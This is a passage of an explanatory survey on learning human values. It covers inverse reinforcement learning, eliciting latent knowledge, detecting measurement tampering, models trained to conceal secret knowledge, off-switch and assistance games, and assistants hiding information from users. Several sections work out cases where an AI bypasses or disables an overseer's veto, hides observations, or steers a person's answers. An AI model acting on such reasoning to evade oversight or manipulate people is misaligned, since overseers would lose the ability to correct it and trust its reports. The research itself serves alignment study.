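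In his example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. She usually doesn't notice it unless a picture shows a news report about mass graves, in which case she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead works only if she can predict their effects and has concepts for those effects. People before modern biology might have had no concept of genetic engineering.

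If the AI uses the overseer's model of the world, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, it may be unable to find the things she cares about. Wentworth thinks some concepts can carry over from one model to the other. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and looking at one tells you something about the others, so even an alien with a very different model could discover them. The concept of lead poisoning would presumably carry over too, but "a healthy aquifer" may not, once designed microbes have turned the rock and water into something new.

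One commenter doubted that a general rule for matching models is the right goal. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to adjust. On this account, the AI should learn how they would want their concepts revised. They also may not want the AI to replace their beliefs with its own. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its overseer doesn't trust that belief, she has reason to object to its plans even if it knows her utility function perfectly.

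### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

People can often predict what others would think of something new. Paul de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident, given other things the cousin probably values, such as health, that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he argues that an AI could make the same kind of inference, but that IRL usually prevents this by representing values as a utility function. A utility function can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps her avoid flu.

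He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome *o* from its effects:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what *o* is worth in itself. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much *o* changes the expected value of another outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose the manager values an outbreak of disease at −100 and thinks that chlorine lowers the yearly risk from 6% to 1%. The impact of chlorine is −1 − (−6) = 5. If the town then installs ultraviolet lamps that keep the risk at 1% with or without chlorine, the impact falls to zero, but an AI that had recorded only "chlorine is worth 5" would keep adding it.

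This criticism applies to a bare list of utilities but is too strong for some kinds of IRL. Bayesian IRL already takes later rewards into account, so a program with a reward for avoiding outbreaks could work out the value of chlorine. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the necessary tools. A harder problem is that, as long as chlorine always prevents disease, the manager's behaviour fits a reward for chlorine just as well as a reward for health. This is the same problem as with the two weights, and she would have to say which reward she means.

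With de Font-Reaulx's formula, the AI could work out what the aquifer microbes' effects on health and the price of water are worth to the overseer. It would still lack r(o), the worth of the living system in itself. The formula also uses the overseer's own probabilities, and she has none for something she has never thought about. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do for people who value smoking because they wrongly think it is harmless.

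### Inferring her concepts along with her goals

An AI might be able to learn from a person's behaviour which concepts she is using. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that she knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation her *construal*, and they infer it together with her reward function:

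P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

The path she took is ζ, and T̃ describes what she thinks her actions lead to under her construal. Standard IRL uses the true T instead.

Rane and colleagues tested this in three small mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Some of the blocks in the way had notches that a person could walk through. A simulated walker preferred the pink goal but took every block to be solid, so she saw a route to pink in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. The program that also inferred her construal correctly identified her preference for pink. When they showed the same paths to 100 people, the people's judgements were much closer to the second program's.

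They also give a limit on how much reward an AI can lose by ignoring the construal:

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

|R|max is the largest reward, and the last factor measures the biggest disagreement between the true consequences of an action and the ones she expects. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the fraction multiplies the largest reward by 90. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies it by 9,900. The guarantee therefore means little for plans whose effects matter over a long time, such as the aquifer.

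The method resembles the belief models in the previous section. The researchers knew about notches and gave the program both construals to choose from. An AI that had a similar list for the waterworks could discover that the manager plans as if pipes never affect the water, and could then tell her about lead. In the aquifer case, it could discover that she has no concept of the living system, but not what she would think of that system if she had the concept.

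### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to make an AI answer questions truthfully when it already understands more than the people it works for. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many devices. Its owner can't operate the devices herself, so an AI chooses the actions. A trained model called the *predictor* takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The owner judges which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

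Some plans are too complicated for the overseer to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond. She could install more cameras, but the AI's search might then find plans that fool all of them.

The predictor can predict what a tampered camera will show, so it seems that its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. The owner's question, whether the diamond is still there, is also simple. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

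To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the owner reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each one depends on some of the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The owner's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". Training could produce either of two reporters:

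- The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts its position into the owner's terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted video, and works out what the owner would conclude from them.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | The owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
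| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph of it in front of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | None that anyone could rely on |

Training can use only the first three rows, and both reporters answer those perfectly, so more examples of the same kind won't distinguish them. If the owner sometimes gets a label wrong, the human simulator makes the same mistake and scores better than the direct translator, so training will favour the simulator. In the water manager's case, the direct translator reports whether the water is safe, while the human simulator reports whether she would think it is.

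### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and colleagues look for a better training method through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. In one proposal, somebody operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what happened. A reporter that simulates the watcher would contradict these labels, but one that simulates a very careful person, who checks for every trick that people know of, would match them. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

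Another proposal is to improve the labels by using AI helpers to extend what people know. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if such helpers work, the predictor could still contain knowledge that people lack, because training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything people would recognise as science. People might then try to adopt the best available model of the world themselves, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, which would leave them with de Blanc's problem.

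Other proposals keep the same data and penalise features that the simulator is likely to have. For example, a preference for simple reporters might help, because the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary. But the dictionary has to grow with the predictor's model, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising because the translator can reuse the predictor's work.

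Training could produce these failures, but nobody can tell from them how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case because they fear that a method that works for today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case method exists.

### Experiments on getting models to reveal what they know

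Researchers can use "quirky" language models to check whether a network represents the truth while it gives a wrong answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 of these models, one for each combination of eight existing models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

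The researchers then trained *probes* on Alice's questions. Probes are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and they might learn to detect either the truth or the answer the network is about to give. On Bob's questions, where these differ, probes on the middle layers mostly detected the truth.

Mallen and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a probe rates a random true statement higher than a random false one. In the hardest test, they trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained with correct answers on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of this gap, reaching nearly 0.8. It closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes trained without answer labels did worse. One well-known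 method of this type closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions together.

An alarm built from the probes learned what the network's activity normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from that. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, although its training included no examples of Bob's errors.

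This is good evidence that a network can represent the truth while it outputs something else. But the experiment's conditions favoured the probes. The networks had trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions, which would have encouraged them to represent those answers, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. The researchers knew the answers even to the "hard" questions. On Wen and colleagues' programs, a similar detector did little better than guessing.

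A second set of experiments is closer to the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases. In one, each case is a short computer program with a vault that holds a "Diamond" object, a protector and a robber. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description of itself includes the word "Diamond". The robber can take the diamond and leave a hard rock, while other lines of code make the vault report the right shine and description.

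The training data had 5,000 simple programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder ones, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there. A detector had to find these without labels identifying them. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none that solved the problem. A model trained on the true answers could easily learn to tell whether the diamond was in the vault, so the difficulty came from the missing labels.

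Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that deny having knowledge that affects their answers. They trained one model to give advice suited to a woman but say that it had no information about the user's gender. A second model gave hints about a secret word, and a third followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. Another language model then had to guess the secret. The most effective techniques were starting the model's answer for it and getting it to write the user's side of the conversation. Techniques that read its internal activity also helped, but less.

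In these tests, the guesser knew what kind of secret to look for, and each secret was something people could put into words. The successful tricks also exploit the fact that a model may have learned to keep a secret only when it speaks as the assistant. A human simulator has learned to answer a different question, so it isn't keeping a secret in this sense. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the first one leaves out. Other researchers train a separate network to decode the model's internal activity.

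In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to get better answers out of flawed feedback. During training, they tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. Afterwards, they tell it that the evaluator is better than any used in training, and hope that it behaves accordingly. They tested this on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, depending on how easily its evaluator was fooled. A label told the model which kind of evaluator it had.

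The researchers then gave the model a label for an evaluator who would never reward it for agreeing with a mistake. With this label, the model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with scrambled labels. The method worked in only six of nine training runs, however. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers and then asked it to be unbiased. Labels raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training.

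For the disinfectant, the label might describe an evaluator who knows everything that happens in the pipes. A model would then answer as that evaluator wishes only if it extrapolated well enough from the evaluators it trained with. The model in the experiment only had to extrapolate from evaluators of varying suggestibility to one with none, on sums that any adult can check.

### When knowing the facts is not enough

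Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to *narrow elicitation*. They want true answers to questions that already mean something to the person, in cases where anyone who understood the situation would agree on the answer. A direct translator would be enough in the lead pipes example. The manager asks whether the water will harm anyone, the translator answers yes, and she rejects the plan.

An AI can sometimes translate what happened into people's concepts even when those concepts are somewhat wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that there was miasma, since that is the nearest thing in their model to what happened. If somebody poisoned the guests, it should say that there was no miasma. The right translation is unclear in cases between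 these two, and narrow elicitation doesn't try to settle it.

The translator can still answer familiar questions about the aquifer, such as whether the water will be fit to drink and whether the wells will run dry. It can't translate the other outcomes because the manager has no concepts for them. The AI could teach her new concepts, but a truthful reporter wouldn't show which ones to teach first, and it wouldn't help with the marsh, where she has all the facts but no settled view.

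Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI can leave such questions to people who will be wiser. In their sketch, a person considers possible versions of herself one day ahead instead of evaluating the distant future. She asks whether each is fed, unharmed and living a normal life, then picks the one she would most trust to decide. That person picks a successor in the same way, and the chain continues until someone understands enough to judge the plan. The AI mainly has to keep people safe and keep their options open, and doesn't need to know in detail what that last person will think.

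Small errors could accumulate along the chain, though Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk when they grow up and change their minds without AI. Deliberate influence is harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Narrow elicitation wouldn't reveal that anything had gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing her with the people she would have become after seeing other advertisements. If almost none of them care about paperclips, the AI should discount the version of her who does.

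But sometimes the unusual case is the healthy one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who can think clearly only in the air they are used to, and who slowly go mad in most other atmospheres. Comparing their judgments across all atmospheres would favour the ones they make when mad. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI should give more weight to conditions similar to those in which people have lived before, and they describe the whole proposal as rough.

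For the aquifer, this would mean keeping the microbes out until the manager or her successors had learned enough to decide. That is reasonable if the town can do without them. It helps less with the marsh, because the residents need water now, and refusing the plan until she can decide leaves them short of water.

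## Keeping the AI unsure, so that it asks, defers or holds back

An AI that can't tell what the water manager would think of a plan can ask her, let her veto the plan, or leave things as they are. Russell's second principle, that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want, is meant to give it a reason to do one of these things. Researchers have used small games to work out how strong that reason is, and found that it depends heavily on what the overseer knows.

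### Two players and one reward function

In ordinary IRL, the AI only watches people act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this. The first is that the robot may pursue the rewards it infers for itself. If it watches people in the morning, it will infer a reward for drinking coffee and try to drink coffee, which nobody wants. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of earning reward for the person. The second flaw is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

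They therefore define a game between a person and a robot. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that depend on both players' actions. After each step, both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ represents what the person wants. She knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Games of this kind are called *assistance games*, and this version is *cooperative IRL*.

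Because the person and the robot share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, so no programmer has to add teaching or learning as a separate goal. In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

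Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess for θ is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

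A person who does what is best for her at that moment, as standard IRL assumes, may teach the robot poorly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot ran maximum-entropy IRL and did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert ones. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration also visited the second-best.

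The person in this game has full information. She and the robot both see the whole state and know what every action leads to, and she also has one kind of knowledge that the robot lacks. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses this to cut the computation needed to solve the game by an exponential factor, and its method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. But the water manager doesn't have full information about the disinfectant, and she can't teach the AI to avoid lead when she doesn't know there is any.

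### What deferring is worth

An AI with a goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the game, the AI has one plan, which is worth U to the overseer, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, perhaps by disabling its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or show her the plan and wait while she decides.

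If she knows U, she lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. Without her, the best the AI can do is act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise. The advantage of waiting is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Even an AI that is almost certain the plan is good loses nothing by showing it to her.

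Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the AI acts alone, it can expect 8 − 4 = 4. If it defers to an overseer who knows U, she stops the plan when it is bad, so the AI can expect 8. If it defers to someone who approves at random half the time, it can expect half of 4, which is 2, so it would do better to act alone.

| Who decides | Chance a good plan goes ahead | Chance a bad plan goes ahead | Expected value |
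|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, acting at once | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| An overseer who knows U | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| An overseer who is right three times in four | 75% | 25% | 5 |
| An overseer who approves 95% of plans, good or bad | 95% | 95% | 3.8 |
| An overseer who approves at random | 50% | 50% | 2 |

If she is right with probability *q*, whether a plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 12*q* − 4, which beats acting alone only if *q* is more than two-thirds. The overseer who approves 95% of plans, good or bad, is in the position of the water manager who doesn't know how a disinfectant will affect the pipes. She can't tell good disinfectants from bad ones, so the AI learns nothing from her approval, and her occasional refusals stop good ones as often as bad ones. An AI that understood this would have a slight reason to bypass her.

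Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the AI's next best option. π(U) is the probability that the overseer approves a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how fast this probability rises as U increases. P(C) is the probability that she overrules what the AI would have done by itself. The second term is the value that her interventions would lose if they were random. Waiting is better only if the first term is larger than this loss. The first term is large if the AI is very unsure what the plan is worth and her approval depends closely on its real worth. If her approval doesn't respond to U at all, the first term is zero and waiting can only be worse than the next best option.

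Their own example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't tell whether it is driving badly, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. An adult judging a thousand-year plan for an aquifer may be in much the same position.

The overseer also has to become a better judge as the AI becomes more confident. If the probability of the bad outcome falls from 20% to 1%, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 9.9, so even perfect oversight adds only 0.2. The AI should wait for an overseer who is sometimes wrong only if she is right more than 98% of the time. If the time she spends answering is worth more than 0.2, the AI shouldn't ask at all.

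To test the effect of keeping an AI unsure, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it a noisy estimate of what a customer wanted and told it that the estimate was more or less reliable than it really was. Exaggerating the noise made the AI more willing to wait, but beyond a point it also made the AI less useful, because it could no longer work out which plan to suggest. The loss was larger when the AI had more plans to choose between, as it would when searching through millions of pump timetables.

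The game also assumes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, that the AI can learn about U only from the overseer's decision. If it could find out U in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn U and then decide for itself. From the AI's point of view, that also earns 8. The overseer would be content with this if the AI really did learn what she wants, but if its model of the human were wrong, it could end up confidently mistaken with nobody able to stop it.

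Two later papers change the assumptions about the overseer, but neither gives her knowledge that she lacks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the particular formula for human error, and shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises a reformulation of the game for representing an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. It instead uses a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one.

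### When each player knows something the other doesn't

When the overseer cannot understand a plan, the AI knows more about the consequences and the overseer knows more about what she wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player only part of the relevant information. They assume that the overseer is perfectly rational and knows the AI's policy, and that both players want the same thing.

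In their example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
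| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the overseer should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The overseer can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and she agrees only on version 2.0. In the best solution, therefore, the AI sometimes acts without permission even though the overseer makes no errors.

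Garber and colleagues also prove in general that if the overseer knows everything the AI knows, there is a best solution in which the AI always waits for her, and that if the AI knows everything she knows, there is a best solution in which it never waits. The original game satisfies the first condition, since the AI has no private information and she knows her own preferences. An AI would satisfy the second if it had learned her preferences and could also predict the consequences better than she could.

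Between these extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking in the best solution. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, because the extra information lets the AI and the overseer run the code in every state except the worst one. Allowing a few more messages between them can also make the AI defer less, although it never reduces the payoff.

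None of this would harm the overseer if the payoff in the game captured everything she cared about, because the AI is designed to bypass her only when doing so raises her payoff on average. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may only approximate her preferences in a form the mathematics can handle. In that case, an AI that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff may be working against her. They also assume that asking her has no drawbacks and that the game lasts one round, which makes deferring look easier than it would be in a waterworks.

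Incomplete information also affects what an AI lets people see. Lang and colleagues showed that RLHF can train an assistant to hide error messages. In a similar example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), the best assistant does the opposite. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and has an even chance of success. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, her best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. With a log, she runs the experiment only after a success, so her expected reward is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. It has no reason to look good, because in an assistance game it earns her actual reward, not her approval.

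However, the best assistant sometimes hides information too. Emmons and colleagues say an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effects but give the user strictly more information. They find three reasons why an assistant with exactly the user's goals might interfere in this way.

The assistant may know something that it can't tell the user. Suppose she is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. If it hides the incompatible ones, she will choose a working version without having to know why. The assistant wouldn't need to hide them if it could send her messages, and Emmons and colleagues prove that unlimited communication always removes this reason for hiding information. But she has to be able to understand the messages and act on them, and Emmons and colleagues expect that in practice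 she sometimes can't.

The assistant may also want to learn her preferences. If she always picks her favourite from whatever she is shown, it might disguise one of two similar computers as a different type to see which type she prefers. Two-way communication removes this reason as well.

The third reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible flags. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a long manual page that gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which flag is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the summary gives her a choice between expected values of 4 and 0, and she can expect about 3.93. With the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the right flag is worth 7 but makes more mistakes when it is worth 1, so she can expect about 3.86. The assistant therefore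 gets her a better result on average by showing her only the summary.

In a simulated shopping game with five products, how many products the assistant should hide depended on how much it knew relative to the user. Each product had one quality that the user could see and one that the assistant might see. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding any product made the user worse off. The more the assistant knew, the more products it should hide. When the user chose almost at random, it was best for the assistant to hide all but one product, in effect choosing for her.

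Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can allow for what it hides, so her beliefs are less precise but not wrong on average. To do this, the water manager would have to know that her AI hides any readings that would confuse her, and roughly which readings those are. She couldn't tell it apart from an AI that hides lead measurements to get its plan approved.

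*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) applies assistance games at a larger scale. In the computer game Minecraft, an assistant helps someone build a house without being told what it should look like, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and plans ahead with a search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and in tests with real people it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This shows that assistance games can work even when a person could want a huge number of different things. The players could see what they were building, though, and could break any block that the assistant put in the wrong place.

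### Could the AI manipulate the answers it learns from?

An AI that asks questions might prefer some answers to others. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argues that cooperative IRL has this problem. He thinks any agent whose goal depends on what it learns will have an incentive to learn something convenient. If the AI assumes that people are perfectly rational, and it can predict and influence what they do, it could force a person to confirm, in words or actions, that she wants whatever is easiest to provide. A more complicated model of human error wouldn't help, in his view, because the AI would interpret terms such as "bias" in whatever way supported the answer it preferred.

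Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that cooperative IRL treats a person's true utility function as a historical fact. In her example, an AI assigns a 40% chance to a person liking heroin, in which case a dose is worth +5 to him, and a 60% chance to him disliking it, in which case it is worth −5. The AI expects him to report his preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not he gets a dose. It doesn't give him heroin, because doing so has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and the AI would learn just as much by asking him without it.

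Christiano made the same point more generally. If what a person wants is fixed before the AI first acts, the AI can't expect any action to move its estimate of those wants in a direction chosen beforehand. If it expected a question to produce the answer "yes" whatever the truth was, it would learn nothing from hearing "yes". Christiano added that even a badly wrong model of the person wouldn't make an AI try to steer its estimate in this way. An AI that doesn't realise it can influence what a person says has no reason to try, and one that does will discount the answer. He wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

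Armstrong answered that the AI could use one model to predict what a person will do and another to interpret that behavior. If a person is told at gunpoint to say that he is happy, a sensible interpreter concludes that he is lying, but one that assumes he is always rational concludes that he likes having a gun pointed at him. In the same way, the AI could predict that someone who has been forced to take heroin will ask for more, and interpret this as a preference for heroin in exactly those circumstances.

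Taylor tried to write down what such an AI would compute. Armstrong said her version wasn't quite what he meant, but it shows how using two models can lead to manipulation. In an example with her figures, the predicting model correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say he likes it, but the interpreting model still treats this as an honest report that is right 80% of the time. The report would therefore raise the AI's probability that the person likes heroin from 40% to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. The AI can calculate this in advance. At that probability, a dose is worth about +2.3, so the AI gives him the heroin.

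Taylor and Christiano both thought this was a strange way to build an AI. Taylor pointed out that the literature on cooperative IRL doesn't describe it and that, as far as she knew, nobody had recommended it. Christiano asked why anyone would use a second model for planning when the first already makes predictions. They are right about cooperative IRL as its inventors defined it. But Christiano conceded that it is very hard to specify how people's behaviour depends on what they want, and he doubted that anyone would manage it.

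Ordinary methods can still produce something close to the two-model AI. In RLHF, a fixed reward model treats people's approval as a reliable sign of a good result, while the system in training gets better at obtaining that approval. Without anyone intending it, the two diverge whenever the system learns to obtain approval that the reward model wrongly counts as a sign of a good result.

The replies also work only if what the person wants is fixed from the beginning, as θ is in the definition of the game. That is reasonable for the disinfectant, since the manager has always minded lead. But she has no settled view of the living system under the town, so her answer may depend on how the AI explains it. If engineers let θ be whatever she concludes after the explanation, the AI's actions help determine θ, and Christiano's argument no longer applies. An AI rewarded according to her conclusion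 would have a reason to give whichever explanation led her to the conclusion that was easiest to satisfy.

### Terrain that the designer never considered

If asking doesn't help, the AI can avoid situations in which it doesn't know what people want, but it first has to recognise them. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a way to find the limits of a written goal. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method infers the true reward function from the one the designer wrote, the problem she had in mind when she wrote it, and a set of possible reward functions.

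The method treats the written reward function as a choice that the designer made, and assumes that she chose well for the environment she was imagining. If w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, w is the list of true weights and M̃ is the imagined environment, then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃(w̃))

Here φ̃(w̃) denotes the feature totals that a robot would collect in M̃ if it did exactly what w̃ rewards. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to writing down a goal. Bayes' rule then turns it into a probability for each possible w.

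In the experiment, the designer imagines a landscape of grass, dirt paths and a target, and writes rewards for these. The robot then has to cross a landscape that also contains lava. M̃ contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever the designer wrote, and the formula gives the same probability for every possible weight on lava. Even if her reward function gives lava a weight of zero, the robot doesn't treat that zero as evidence of how she values lava. A robot that took the written rewards literally would cross the lava whenever that was the shorter way.

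Being unsure about lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the route around the lava scores −10 and the route through it scores −7 plus the value of lava, which the robot thinks is equally likely to be −8, 0 or +8. Those values average 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward goes through. The robot in the experiment instead draws a sample of reward functions from its beliefs and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. The lava route could score as low as −15, so the robot goes around.

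The same rule changes the AI's choice in the previous section between clear but unsafe water and safe water that cost 6 more. An AI that split the manager's two weights evenly preferred the unsafe water. If it plans for the worst possible split instead, the unsafe water is worth 0 and the safe water is still worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the AI delivers safe water without having to ask her.

This approach is also promising for the disinfectant case. The AI predicts that lead will reach people's taps, which didn't happen under any of the plans that the manager has judged and lived with. It could hold back for this reason alone, without a model of what she believes. But this works only if the engineers don't count her approval of an earlier leaded supply as an informed judgement. If they do, the AI will treat lead as familiar and lose its caution in the case where she made her mistake.

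### Assuming the worst

We have good reason to expect unfamiliar states to be worse than familiar ones. People evolved to live in surroundings roughly like their current ones and have long arranged them to suit themselves, so a large random change would almost certainly make things worse. If an obviously better arrangement were within easy reach, somebody would probably have tried it.

Searching for the best proposal creates another problem, because the AI tends to choose plans it has overestimated. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will be overestimated by about 32 on average, because it has the largest positive error. Errors are likely to be largest for states that nobody has experienced, so the plan that looks best will tend to lead to such states. Lowering the scores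 of unfamiliar plans counteracts this, just as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimate does for answers that few labellers have compared.

The size of the penalty is hard to choose, because every plan is new in some respect. For example, nobody has ever rested pump 17 for eleven minutes at dawn. Engineers would want the AI to ignore that but be cautious about a new chemical in the pipes. To specify this, they have to decide which features matter, and they may leave out the important one. The lava was easy to recognise because it was a separate type of terrain on the map. If the AI gives every unfamiliar feature the worst value it considers possible, it will reject everything except what the town already does.

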